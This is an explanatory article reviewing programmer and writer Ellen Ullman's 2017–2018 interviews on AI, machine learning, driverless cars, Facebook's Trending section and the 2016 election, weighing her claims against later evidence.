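# Ellen Ullman's interviews on AI, algorithms and Silicon Valley after Life in Code (2017–2018)

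## Who is Ellen Ullman, and where did she speak about Life in Code?

Ellen Ullman is an American writer who worked for about twenty years as a programmer and software engineer. She wrote her first program in 1978, began writing about the work in 1994, and became known for a memoir, *Close to the Machine* (1997). Her essay collection *Life in Code: A Personal History of Technology* came out on 8 August 2017. She talked about it into 2018 on the radio, on podcasts, on stage and in print. The questions went well beyond the book, covering artificial intelligence, Facebook, the election of Donald Trump, and the narrow group of people who write Silicon Valley's software.

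Ullman majored in English at Cornell University and wrote an honors thesis on the time sequence of *Macbeth*. In Ullman and Davidow's *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (2017), part of a long discussion on the WELL, an early online community, she credited that thesis with giving her the courage to write BASIC, a beginners' language notorious for tangled programs. After graduating she moved to San Francisco, where she saw an early microcomputer called the TRS-80 in a Radio Shack window on Market Street and bought it on impulse. She told the radio show Knowledge at Wharton that she found out only afterwards that it involved programming. It took her months of frustration to get a program to run. Business computing was growing fast and employers needed people who could code, so she got a job.

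Ullman's early colleagues included a former Sufi dancer and someone with an unfinished doctorate in art history, according to Salon's *A woman’s path to becoming a programmer* (2018). By the early to mid-1980s, computer science had become a university department of its own, and most new hires were young men with degrees in it. Ullman had no such degree and learned on the job as she moved closer to the kernel, the guarded center of an operating system, where the most prestigious code runs. At one start-up she was the first engineer on the payroll. An excerpt in Ullman's *Life in Machines* (2017) describes three engineers at three workstations in a large room, where, by her account, she talked to no one for two years.

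She came to writing by accident too. In 1994 James Brook, who was co-editing the City Lights anthology *Resisting the Virtual Life*, phoned to ask for a contribution. The next night, stuck on some code, she opened a word processor and wrote about how programming feels from the inside. She told that story in Meis's *Ellen Ullman*, an interview for the website Literary Hub. The essay led to *Close to the Machine*, and two novels followed. *The Bug* grew out of a persistent software fault in her own work, as Lopatto notes in *How Silicon Valley’s past predicts its future*, an interview for The Verge. *By Blood* (2012) is about a professor who eavesdrops on a psychologist's sessions. After *By Blood* she swore off technology as a subject, but her editor talked her back into it.

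The essays in *Life in Code* run from 1994 to 2017, but Ullman revised some of them. She told Meis that she kept the opening of the 1994 essay almost verbatim. In Lebkowsky and Ullman's *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code* (2017), the opening part of the WELL discussion, she called the piece on the year-2000 bug "much changed" from the version in *Wired*. She had disliked the magazine's editing so much that she asked it to take her name off the piece. A passage with an old date may therefore differ from what readers saw at the time, which matters to anyone reading the book for early warnings.

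### The Portapak and the bulk tank

Ullman traces her skepticism to a failure with a video camera. She told the story briefly on the WELL and at length in "The Party Line", a 2015 essay reprinted in *Life in Code* (Ullman, 2017).

In 1970 Ullman was living in a barely heated farmhouse in dairy country outside Ithaca, New York. She got to know a neighboring family, whom she calls the Richards, who were living in a converted outbuilding after a fire destroyed their house. Ullman then moved into town and helped found the Ithaca Video Project, which won a $10,000 grant from the New York State Council on the Arts. The group spent the money on an editing deck and a Sony Portapak, a video recorder that one person could carry and operate alone. A Portapak cost $1,500, while earlier video equipment had cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Groups across the country bought Portapaks because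 they believed, as Ullman did, that cheap video would weaken broadcasters' control over what people saw. She has often compared the mood to the one that accompanied the arrival of the personal computer.

Then the local milk cooperative decided to stop collecting milk in cans and to buy only from farms that installed a bulk tank, which its trucks could pump out. A tank cost tens of thousands of dollars. As Ullman remembers it, a farm needed about sixty cows to make one worthwhile, and the Richards had half that. She and a colleague filmed Mrs. Richard walking her land and talking about what the tank would do to them, and they showed the tape wherever they could. At a meeting of the cooperative's farmers, the audience watched impassively and asked no questions, and the cooperative went ahead with the change.

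Ullman grants that bulk milk collection was more efficient and might have lowered prices for consumers. But she stopped believing that a small machine in the hands of ordinary people could hold off a big one in the hands of the organization that controlled their market, which is a narrower lesson than distrust of machines. She extends this to the internet with a pun on "bulk collection," applying the phrase first to milk and then to personal records.

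Ullman writes that she came to understand what had kept her wary some forty years later, as she began to recall the Richards. The essay dates the Portapak to 1971 and the TRS-80 to 1979, but she told interviewers 1972 and 1978. More significantly, the interviews seldom mention the farmers. Those in Salon, Knowledge at Wharton and Literary Hub include the Portapak only as a happy prelude to the TRS-80, though editors may have cut the rest. On the WELL, she recalled a different route into computing. She had quit a small Marxist-Leninist-Maoist group after too many self-criticism sessions, and took up symbolic logic to get away from politics.

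### How she described her own standing

Reviewers often called Ullman a pioneer, and Kirkus Reviews did so in the first sentence of its starred review of *Life in Code*. Ullman told Knowledge at Wharton that on the technical side she was "an ordinary computer programmer", not a pioneer. She compared programmers like herself to the altos in a chorus, whose part the music needs but nobody goes out singing. *Ellen Ullman's Life in Code*, Johnston's interview for the newsletter Lenny Letter, likewise reports that she "insists she is only a programmer".

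Ullman called herself a skeptic, but usually added that she loved the work. She could not have spent two decades at it otherwise. On the WELL she wrote, "I love computing technology; hate who controls it and what they do with it." She also admitted there that decades among true believers had made her push back harder than she might have liked, which may explain why a claim of hers sometimes sounds too sweeping.

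Ullman told both Knowledge at Wharton and Salon that she was not a futurist. She was sorry that some of what she had written years before had come true, and she left the next part to younger people. She did want credit for having seen things early, though. In her first post on the WELL, she complained that journalists were only now discovering what she and other members had been "sounding alarms" about for more than twenty years.

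Ullman is most authoritative on what she experienced directly: how programmers work, how systems fail, and how the men she worked with treated her. By 2017 she had left day-to-day programming, and on the newest AI methods she seems to have been an informed observer who did not claim to have built such systems.

### Where she spoke, and what survives

The book came out during a bad summer for Silicon Valley's reputation. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had resigned in June after reports of discrimination and harassment at the company. On 7 August, the day before publication, Google fired James Damore, an engineer whose memo argued that biological differences helped explain why so few women worked in technology. Trump, in his first year as president, was using Twitter to bypass the press and his own staff. A special counsel, Robert Mueller, was investigating Russian interference in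 the 2016 election, and by October people were asking Ullman what Facebook could do about such interference. Lopatto interviewed Ullman in late July, before the Google memo became public, so the memo appears in the introduction to that interview but not in Ullman's answers.

The printed interviews are the best evidence of Ullman's actual words, but most were edited. The Verge, Salon and Lenny Letter all say they condensed and edited the conversation, and Knowledge at Wharton published an edited transcript. Some errors remain. In The Verge, she praises "Cynthia Bielburg", presumably the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. Kirkus Reviews' *Ellen Ullman*, a feature by Gregory McNamee, quotes her but includes few of the questions. Her WELL posts and Literary Hub answers are closer to her own wording. She typed the posts herself, misspellings included, and the answers also look written, since the paragraph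 on the Portapak matches one published under her name in *Life in Machines*.

The other appearances survive as recordings with a few lines of description:

- KQED's *Ellen Ullman Reflects on Her 'Life in Code' and the Early Days*, from the San Francisco station's program Forum
- Note to Self's *Forty Years of Coding In a Man's World* (2017), a podcast from WNYC in New York
- Zarrow's *Laura Zarrow with Ellen Ullman on 'Life in Code'* (2017), from Women@Work, the second of the two Wharton radio programs
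- a bookstore conversation on video from the literary magazine ZYZZYVA
- Literary Arts' *Doree Shafrir and Ellen Ullman (Rebroadcast)*, a festival session with a novelist who had just published a satire of start-ups
- CIIS's *Ellen Ullman*, a talk for the California Institute of Integral Studies

Some dates come from ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Ellen Ullman*, an index that lists when episodes were released, which may be well after the conversations took place. CIIS dates its event 7 February 2018, but the index lists the podcast under the same day, so the talk may have been earlier.

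| Date | Outlet and host | Format and what survives | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2017; published 29 August | The Verge, Lopatto | Interview; condensed transcript | Start-up culture, AI, driverless cars, Facebook |
| 8 August 2017 (release) | Kirkus podcast, listed by ivy.fm | Episode shared with the novelist Karin Slaughter; audio | The new book |
| 10 August 2017 | Forum, KQED | Radio, 52 minutes; audio and summary | Coding as a craft, San Francisco, working culture |
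| September 2017 | City Lights, Oscar Villalon of ZYZZYVA | Bookstore talk and reading; video | The new book |
| 20 September 2017 | WNYC, Note to Self | Podcast, 18 minutes; audio and show notes | Women in technology |
| From 14 October 2017 | The WELL, Lebkowsky and Ullman | Online discussion over about two weeks; her own typed posts | The book, algorithms, organizing |
| 16 October 2017 (release) | Knowledge at Wharton | Radio; edited transcript | Women in programming, the year-2000 bug, automation |
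| 25 October 2017 | Women@Work, Zarrow | Radio, 55 minutes; audio and summary | Effects of the digital revolution |
| 2017; recording released 15 March 2018 | Portland Book Festival, Literary Arts, with Doree Shafrir; moderator Jazmine Hughes | Panel; audio and summary | Women in technology, past and present |
| 7 February 2018 (release) | CIIS, Carolyn Cooke | Public talk; recording | The internet and social change |
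| 27 May 2018 | Salon, Alli Joseph | Interview; condensed transcript | Becoming a programmer, the two technology booms |
| Undated | Kirkus Reviews, Gregory McNamee | Feature article with quotations | Connected devices, corporate control |
| Undated | Literary Hub, Meis | Interview in print | Code and human nature, who writes software |
| Undated | Lenny Letter, Johnston | Interview; condensed transcript | Trump and Twitter, disruption, sexism at work |

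Ullman's other appearances included the podcast Track Changes in December 2017 and a conference in Toronto in March 2018. *Women were here first*, by Ullman and Evans, reproduces a September 2018 conversation at the Hirshhorn Museum, mostly about the early history of women in computing.

### Algorithms and machine learning

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. For example, a program can list trending stories by counting the clicks on each story over the past hour, sorting the stories by that count, and showing the top ten. The procedure doesn't check whether a story is true, and somebody chose to count clicks. Ullman mostly uses the word for software that ranks posts or makes decisions about people. In the thread with Ullman and Davidow, WELL member Craig Maudlin objected that everyday usage had come to exclude algorithms performed by humans. He had a point, since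 a clerk working through a rulebook is also following an algorithm.

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing its rules line by line. To build a spam filter, for example, a programmer can write a list of suspicious words, or can collect thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or genuine and train a program on them. The program gives every word a numerical weight, adds up the weights in each message to classify it, and adjusts the weights whenever the result disagrees with the human label. After many rounds, the weights sort new messages fairly well, although no person chose them. A programmer can still read the weights in a filter this simple and see which words count against a message. But a large neural network has millions or billions of weights that act on one another, and reading them one by one explains very little, even to the people who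 built it.

On Knowledge at Wharton, Ullman described this as "programs that write programs that write programs". The description is loose, because training of this kind produces a set of numbers rather than new source code, and people still write the training procedure and choose the data. Her conclusion that the people who build such a system can see its results without knowing how it reached them is sounder. It also weakens the reassurance she gave in nearly every printed interview, that people wrote the software and can change it. She told Lopatto that this would become "less and less true" with machine learning.

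## What did she say about artificial intelligence?

When Lopatto asked whether her feelings about AI had changed since she last wrote about it, Ullman first distinguished humanoid robots from the AI in cars. Her view of humanoid robots had not changed, and she thought most computer scientists had come to share it. She said the big use of AI by then was in data science, where people write algorithms that search huge amounts of data for signs of what someone will do next. She spent the rest of her answer on driverless cars, which she expected to arrive, but she listed many obstacles.

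In the printed interviews, Ullman worried about biased results, software that nobody can explain, and people losing control of decisions. Neither she nor her interviewers mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, or human extinction, and neither idea appears in her WELL posts up to 27 October 2017. Both ideas were in the news at the time. In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilization. Either idea may have come up in the recordings that have no transcript, such as the one from KQED.

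### Bodies, other people and a robot at dinner

*Harper's* printed Ullman's essay "Programming the Post-Human" in October 2002, so her argument about AI is older than Lopatto's estimate of about a decade. She returned to the subject in *The American Scholar* with *Dining with Robots* (Ullman, 2004). She argued against researchers who treated the mind as software that could in principle run on any hardware. Sentience, the capacity to feel, "is integral to the substrate from which it arose", she wrote (quoted in Talbott, 2002). In her account, intelligence evolved as one of many ways for a body to stay alive, eat and reproduce, so designers who leave out the body omit the source of the intelligence they are trying to copy.

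By 2017 Ullman considered this part "fairly settled", and told Lopatto that people paid too little attention to the other part, the social nature of knowledge. People start life helpless and have to learn very quickly who is safe and who means harm. She thought this more basic to survival than picking berries or fearing a saber-toothed tiger. Such learning depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the understanding that another person has an inner life like one's own. She said a person's sense of self also comes from these dealings with others.

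She credited the last idea to someone whose name appears in the transcript as "Cynthia Bielburg". This is almost certainly Cynthia Breazeal, because a response to *Life in Code* from the technical publisher O'Reilly names Breazeal as an important voice in the book's discussion of robotics. As a doctoral student at MIT, Breazeal built Kismet, a humanoid robotic head that American Scientist (2003) describes as a first step toward a machine that could engage a person in many of the ways another human can.

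Breazeal is an awkward ally for Ullman. If a self develops through interaction, an engineer can respond by building a machine that interacts, and Kismet was an attempt to do so. The social argument sets a requirement for robots but gives no reason why they could never meet it, so Ullman's case still depends on her argument about the body.

Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and responsibility, agreed with Ullman that bodies matter but found her explanation circular, because she traced sentience to the body's desire to live, and a desire is already a form of sentience. He also pointed out that she called evolution a "sloppy programmer", which reintroduced the software metaphor she was attacking. The criticism of circularity is fair against the *Harper's* essay, which tried to explain where sentience comes from. It applies less to what she told Lopatto, which was mostly about how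 people learn.

The robot dinner guest comes from the later essay. Ullman told Meis that in it she plans a lavish dinner and imagines inviting a robot. The robot cannot enjoy the food and wine, so as a good host she wonders what it would enjoy. She was thinking of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who argued that what matters in our treatment of animals is whether they can suffer. Ullman reversed his test and asked whether she could grant her guest sentience if she could recognize its pleasures. She tried to befriend the robot and failed, because the pleasures she could imagine for it were standardization and consistency, which she thought hostile to human pleasures.

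That result depends on the pleasures she gave it, which resemble the preferences of a supermarket chain. The essay describes them in a scene at a supermarket checkout, where scanners read the bar codes on packaged food. "Robots aren't becoming us, I feared; we are becoming them," she wrote there. She told Meis that she feared a society in which email and mobile phones carry work into the home and long, messy dinners become rare, not humanoid robots as such. On the WELL, a member brought up Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which describes analysts choosing data to stand in for people's lives until the data replace the lives. When he asked whether this was part of how "we are becoming them", she answered only "Yes" (Lebkowsky and Ullman).

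Large language models, which learn mostly from text, are the hardest test of her position. They have no bodies and no childhood, yet by 2026 they could write working software and prove theorems. They also do well at the social skill Ullman considered primary. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at once, then say which was the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a young, introverted person familiar with internet culture, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction.

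If embodied knowledge means that nothing can reason or converse well without a body of its own, language models refute it. A weaker version survives, because people with bodies wrote the text the models are trained on, much of it to and about one another, and the models may be drawing on that social knowledge second-hand. This seems plausible, but it could too easily be used to explain away every success. It also changes Ullman's claim, because the learner would no longer need a social life to use knowledge that came from other people's.

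None of this settles whether a machine can enjoy a dinner. The O'Reilly writer could imagine a program that plays Go, collects the mail and asks passers-by for a game, but not one that wanted to play. He was unsure whether this showed a limit on what people can build or a failure of his own imagination. The same doubt applies to Ullman's dinner party, even if a machine can chat convincingly for five minutes.

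### ZIP codes and the missing customers

Ullman complained that in data science, a system trained on existing records "just learns from the present". She gave the example of a company asking which ZIP codes are good for business. The system will pick the ones that were good before, which are the rich ones, and it will not suggest that there might be promising customers the company has never met.

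Suppose a grocery-delivery firm has served two wealthy ZIP codes and never a third, poorer one. A program trained on its orders scores the first two highly. It has no orders from the third, so it gives that one a low score or a guess based on other poor areas. The firm advertises where the scores are high and collects more orders there. The next round of training then has more evidence about the same two places and still none about whether the third is a bad market.

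Real cases are similar. In April 2016 Bloomberg mapped Amazon's same-day delivery service and found that it excluded predominantly Black ZIP codes in several cities, including Roxbury in Boston. Amazon said that race played no part and that it had considered where Prime subscribers lived and how far away its warehouses were. Counting existing customers can be enough to produce this pattern. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

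Ullman went too far in saying that AI "can't explore". A programmer can tell a system to spend a twentieth of its advertising budget on ZIP codes picked at random and to learn from the results. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself and found moves that startled professionals. But a Go program can play millions of games cheaply, and the rules determine who won. The delivery firm has to spend money to learn anything about the third neighborhood, and somebody has to decide the money is worth spending. Ullman allowed for this when she added that the AI does not ask such questions "unless the human beings directed it".

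### Old code and code without an author

In Lebkowsky and Ullman, a question about Y2K, the year-2000 bug, leads Ullman to her worry about machine learning. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Ullman told Knowledge at Wharton that this had been a rational choice when memory was scarce. It became a problem because the programs stayed in use for so long. Programmers had to go back into machine code from the 1960s, sometimes without a backup, and some told her they were shocked to find it still running. They repaired it, and nothing major failed.

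On the WELL, Ullman said the underlying problem was now worse. A programmer's work has to fit with other code in the company, which is "often ancient and poorly understood", and with outside vendors' modules, whose workings the programmer cannot see. She was more scared by how algorithms were shaping medical procedures, financial markets, people's choice of sexual partners and what appeared on social media. She said that with machine learning, where "algorithms write algorithms write algorithms", even the original programmers could not follow the code, and she concluded that human beings were losing agency. She seems to have meant the power to understand and change the decisions that govern them.

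Y2K is a good comparison in one respect, since in both cases an organization depends on software that nobody there can fully explain. But a person wrote each line of the 1960s code for a reason, and a patient programmer could work out that reason, which is how the repairs succeeded. The weights of a neural network have no such reasons behind them, so more time and better records would not make a large network readable, though they would have solved much of the Y2K problem.

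She was right about how hard this would be. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the AI company Anthropic, says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. His team is shifting toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. Developers can therefore see more of how a model reaches its results than Ullman's description suggests, but far less than a programmer can learn from ordinary code.

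Ullman's inference that people lose agency when algorithms are opaque needs more support than she gave it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a company can test, restrict or switch off a model that it cannot explain. She told Knowledge at Wharton that machine learning sometimes had "disastrous results", but she named none. The loss of agency is easier to see in someone refused a loan or a treatment because of an unexplained score, who has little basis for challenging the decision. Secrecy can have the same effect even when the software is simple. Ullman told Meis that algorithms might or might not be full of bias and that "we can't tell because they are not open to public view". A law could require a company to disclose its algorithms, but a loan applicant would not learn much from the published weights of a large network.

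### Driverless cars

Ullman preferred the word "driverless" to "self-driving" because it makes clear that engineers are removing the driver. She told Kirkus Reviews that a modern car is a robot, that she disliked how many decisions it makes, and that she had bought the oldest and simplest one she could find.

Her main example was a four-way stop, an American junction where every driver must halt and, if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. She told Lopatto that the first Google car crash she had heard of happened at one. The car followed the rule, but human drivers work out who goes first with a glance or a wave, or by noticing that someone is approaching too fast to stop. She was partly guessing about the crash, saying that the car "probably" crashed in the intersection at low speed.

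The best-known report of a Google car in trouble at a four-way stop involves no crash. Matt Richtel and Conor Dougherty wrote in *The New York Times* in 2015 that a car in a 2009 test could not get across because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. The first crash for which Google accepted some of the blame came in February 2016 in Mountain View, California, when one of its cars pulled out around some sandbags at about two miles an hour and hit the side of a bus. The software had predicted that the bus would give way, and so had the test driver. Ullman may have merged the two stories. Both support her point about reading other drivers, though in the second a human made the same mistake as the software.

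On the WELL she went further and said that developers were not trying to reproduce the best of human driving. She said they assumed people were too fallible to learn from, so their code would discard a century of experience with cars. That was wrong, or soon became so. In December 2018 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, described ChauffeurNet, a driving program trained on the equivalent of about 60 days of expert human driving. Imitation alone was not enough, so the researchers also had to add artificial examples of collisions and of cars drifting off course.

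The safety record since then goes against her. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury. They also had 96 percent fewer crashes with any injury in collisions between vehicles at intersections, the setting of Ullman's example. The results deserve some caution because Waymo was evaluating its own product, but the gap is large.

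Four-way stops caused trouble again in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked the streets.

Some of Ullman's engineering objections to self-driving cars have held up better than others. On the day she spoke to Lopatto, she had read that hackers had broken into a Tesla again after the company patched an earlier flaw. The hackers were security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, who reported the new flaws to Tesla. Her general point that a car that depends on the internet is open to attack still stands. She also expected that cars from rival makers would have to communicate through a shared interface, and she knew from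 experience that systems break at such interfaces. Each maker would keep its own software secret and interpret the standard slightly differently. This argument draws most on her expertise, but it assumes a design that Waymo did not need, because Waymo's cars rely on their own sensors and maps and can drive among vehicles that send them no data.

Ullman thought driverless cars would need fresh lane markings and constant data from city governments about road work, and she doubted that anyone would pay for them. Waymo instead put its cars on existing streets after mapping them in detail. By the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and had provided more than 14 million rides that year. Uber, by comparison, handled over 11 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in 2024. Ullman had predicted on the WELL that self-driving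 cars would come, "but not soon on a mass basis", and eight years later that was a fair description.

She told Johnston that Uber was using drivers only until it could replace them with self-driving cars. Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020, but it began replacing drivers with Waymo's cars in 2025, when its app started offering Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta.

Ullman found driverless cars hardest to imagine in New York, because the city could barely pay to keep its century-old subway running. In August 2025 the city gave Waymo permission to test up to eight cars, with a specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed allowing paid driverless rides elsewhere in the state, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. The obstacle was a state law that requires a driver, which taxi drivers had campaigned to keep, and the cost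 of new roads played little part.

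## What did she say about Facebook, Twitter and the 2016 election, and had she foreseen it?

In most of the printed interviews, Ullman traced Trump's use of Twitter back to disintermediation, the removal of people who stand between the public and goods or information, such as brokers, librarians, editors and journalists. She told Johnston that she saw this happening as early as 1998. Bankers had used the word in the 1960s for savers who took their money out of banks and bought securities directly, and the web industry had adopted it by the late 1990s. Ullman found that people in Silicon Valley shrugged when she tried to discuss it, because they thought the process was inevitable and good.

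### The billboard and the museum

"The Museum of Me", an essay in *Life in Code*, is dated 1998. Ullman describes a sky-blue billboard she kept passing in San Francisco that fall, an ad for a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment with the message that the world now really did revolve around the reader. She thought the computer industry, unlike the many other businesses that flatter their customers, was building what it advertised, a market in which each buyer would deal only with a web page. Companies first had to persuade people that agents and brokers were incompetent or self-interested, and then that serving yourself was a kind of freedom. She expected that only the very wealthy would still have people to serve them.

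She applied the same reasoning to knowledge. David Ross, then director of the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, had told an audience that people no longer needed him or his curators, because a questioner named Bill could go online and create "the museum of Bill". Ullman wondered what Bill could talk about with Mary, whose museum was showing something else. She thought that people make a culture by arguing about things they have all seen, and that democracy likewise needs people who cannot avoid one another and so have to settle their differences.

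In the passage closest to the events of 2016, she wrote that people who held far-fetched ideas once had to move to a desert or a mountain compound, and that the discomfort limited the growth of cults and extreme parties. Now they could sit at home in a "private thought bubble" and read only websites that agreed with them. One of her examples, the belief that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction still lie under the sands of Iraq, must date from after the 2003 invasion. The passage as printed is therefore not a warning from 1998, although she may have been updating an older one.

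The rest is easier to date. Ullman's *The Museum of Me* appeared in *Harper's* in May 2000 and grew out of a keynote she gave at the University of Vermont in October 1999. The New Republic's *Hacking Technology’s Boys’ Club* (2016) dates her prediction about the wealthy to 1999. The *Harper's* text already had the passage on disintermediation, including its list of librarians, teachers and editors, in almost the same words as in the book. One of her revisions for the book changed the "near-complete commercialization" of the web to the more cautious "growing commercialization". Either date is years before Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006.

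Her forecast about commerce was partly right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and 74,000 in 2014. She had also listed real-estate agents, but the National Association of Realtors found that the share of home buyers who used one rose from 69 percent in 2001 to 87 percent in 2017.

The essay's list does not name journalists, though Ullman usually mentioned them in the interviews, and she did not imagine a politician using the web to bypass the press. More importantly, the essay has people picking what goes into their own museums and does not anticipate that a company's software would pick for them, as Facebook's does. Facebook has become a new and much larger intermediary, replacing many of the old ones.

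### The arrow

Ullman told Lopatto that an arrow "began flying in the late 90s" and had landed at Trump's feet. She used the image again with Johnston and Salon. In Kirkus Reviews, she said "we" shot the arrow, meaning the people who built the internet. On Knowledge at Wharton, she described a spool of thread unwinding over twenty-odd years and borrowed Lopatto's phrase "ugly blossom" for the result.

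The image combines several separate claims: that web companies told people they could do without intermediaries, that people came to distrust journalists and experts and gathered online with others who agreed with them, and that Trump could then talk directly to supporters who believed him over the press.

She had evidence for what the companies said and for what Trump did. Besides the billboard and Ross's remark, her essay describes a computer company's television commercial that cuts from a ruined city to a cozy house, with the line "Wouldn't you rather be at home?" Trump's tweets were public, and anyone could see him bypassing his advisers. She offered little evidence for the change in the public except the order of events. She listed websites for people who rejected evolution or believed in Jewish conspiracies, but the existence of these sites doesn't show that the number of such people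 had grown.

Distrust of the press is also older than the web. Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 53 percent in 1997 and 32 percent in 2016. Nearly half of that fall had happened by 1997, when fewer than one American household in five had internet access. Television influenced politics too. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

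Trump didn't really bypass journalists, either. In 2018 Gallup estimated that about 8 percent of Americans followed him on Twitter, while 76 percent saw, read or heard at least a fair amount about his tweets. Many of that 76 percent must have learned of the tweets from the news organizations he was attacking.

The best evidence on votes suggests that Twitter slightly hurt Trump in 2016. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (2024), Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that a 10 percent increase in a county's Twitter users lowered his share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points. To measure this, they looked at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2007, where Twitter first took off. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined that month still had more Twitter users years later, for reasons that had little to do with politics.

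Nearly everything Ullman said about Trump in these interviews concerns how he behaved in office. On Knowledge at Wharton, she suggested that anger over automation in industry had perhaps led to his election, but she did not say in any of the interviews that Twitter had elected him.

### Facebook and its missing editors

When Ullman mentioned Facebook as an example of social media, Lopatto replied that the company was so afraid of human judgment that it had fired a group of editors, and that it blamed the algorithm whenever something went wrong, "as though nobody wrote the algorithm". Lopatto's complaint fits Ullman's own view that people write algorithms and can change them. Google also blamed its algorithms that November, when it had to explain some embarrassing tweets in its search results. It said that its ranking algorithms were surfacing a conversation that changed second by second.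 Poynter (2017) quoted a Gizmodo writer who said that Google, Twitter and Facebook all regularly shifted blame this way.

Lopatto was right about the dismissals. The editors were contractors who chose and described topics for Trending, a short list of news beside Facebook's main feed. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported a former contractor's claim that colleagues had kept conservative stories off the list. Facebook said it found no systematic bias, but on 26 August it dismissed the team and let software choose the topics, with engineers checking the results. Within three days Trending was promoting a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Caitlin Dewey of *The Washington Post* then monitored the list for about three weeks and found five fake stories and three badly inaccurate ones.

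Ullman told Lopatto that Nazi sites and fake news had ended up in Facebook's Trending section and that Facebook "had to go back to human editors". The fake news is better documented than the Nazi sites, and Facebook never brought the editors back. In January 2017 it began to favor topics that several publishers were covering, and in June 2018 it closed Trending. She may have been thinking of the reviewers Facebook was hiring in 2017, whose job was to remove posts rather than edit Trending.

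She also said that software can judge what is trending only by the number of clicks. Trending actually picked topics by surges in the number of people posting about them, and the main feed ranked posts by predicting how each user would react. Her point still holds, because neither measure shows whether a story is true. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a Californian who set out in 2013 to prove how easily disinformation spreads and ended up with a business of twenty-five employees. His fake story about the death of an FBI agent in the Clinton email case was shared half a million times.

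Later reporting supports her view that people were responsible for the ranking. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* in 2021 that Facebook's feed began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. Someone at Facebook chose that weight, and Facebook later cut it to zero for the angry face.

Ullman also disliked Facebook's control over how people expressed themselves. She remembered when the big thing was to have your own web page that didn't look like anything from Microsoft or Apple, though she conceded that not everyone could make one. Facebook gave its users a standard page and then kept changing it, from wall to timeline to status, over their protests. She compared this to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that Coca-Cola, unlike Facebook, had to back away from when customers complained. She had described the same loss of control in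 "The Museum of Me", where a website rearranges its buttons overnight and expert users become beginners again.

### Who can judge billions of posts?

In the Lopatto interview, Ullman said that trending news needed a human being to evaluate it. In Lebkowsky and Ullman that October, her only comment on hate speech, fake news and Russian interference was that Facebook was "a big ball of algorithms" and that humans couldn't possibly curate billions of posts.

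The two remarks conflict less than they seem to, because a small team can read a short list of topics but nobody can read every post before it appears. A company can still pay people to review the posts that users or software flag, and Facebook was already doing so, as a WELL member posting as Karish pointed out in reply to Ullman. Politically outspoken women had told Karish that Facebook banned them after other users repeatedly flagged their posts, and that it usually rejected their appeals. Karish's friend, a senior Facebook employee, said that the rules were enforced by very junior staff, or contractors in "boiler rooms in India" (Lebkowsky and Ullman).

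That was second-hand, but later reporting makes it credible. Casey Newton, in *The Trauma Floor* (2019), found contractors in Phoenix moderating Facebook posts for $28,800 a year, when the median Facebook employee earned $240,000. Facebook reported that its software had found only 38 percent of the hate speech removed in early 2018 before users reported it.

Maudlin, the member who wanted the word "algorithm" to cover people too, thought Ullman's point about losing agency described the problem better. He was right, and her point still holds after Karish's correction. A contractor who applies someone else's rules to hundreds of posts a day has little more power to change those rules than the user whose account disappears. Karish later said that internet companies had grown rich on systems too large for people to supervise directly, and preferred to ignore the harm. This economic explanation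 may account for Facebook's choices better than the fear of human judgment that Lopatto described, since reviewers cost money.

### Did the web drive people apart?

Ullman was annoyed with journalists who had only just noticed these problems, including Farhad Manjoo of *The New York Times*, whom she considered generally perceptive. She also mocked a headline in that paper, "Silicon Valley Is Not Your Friend", with "What a discovery!" But others had also noticed the problems early, and some had reached a wide public. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who filtered their own news would lose the shared experience a democracy needs.

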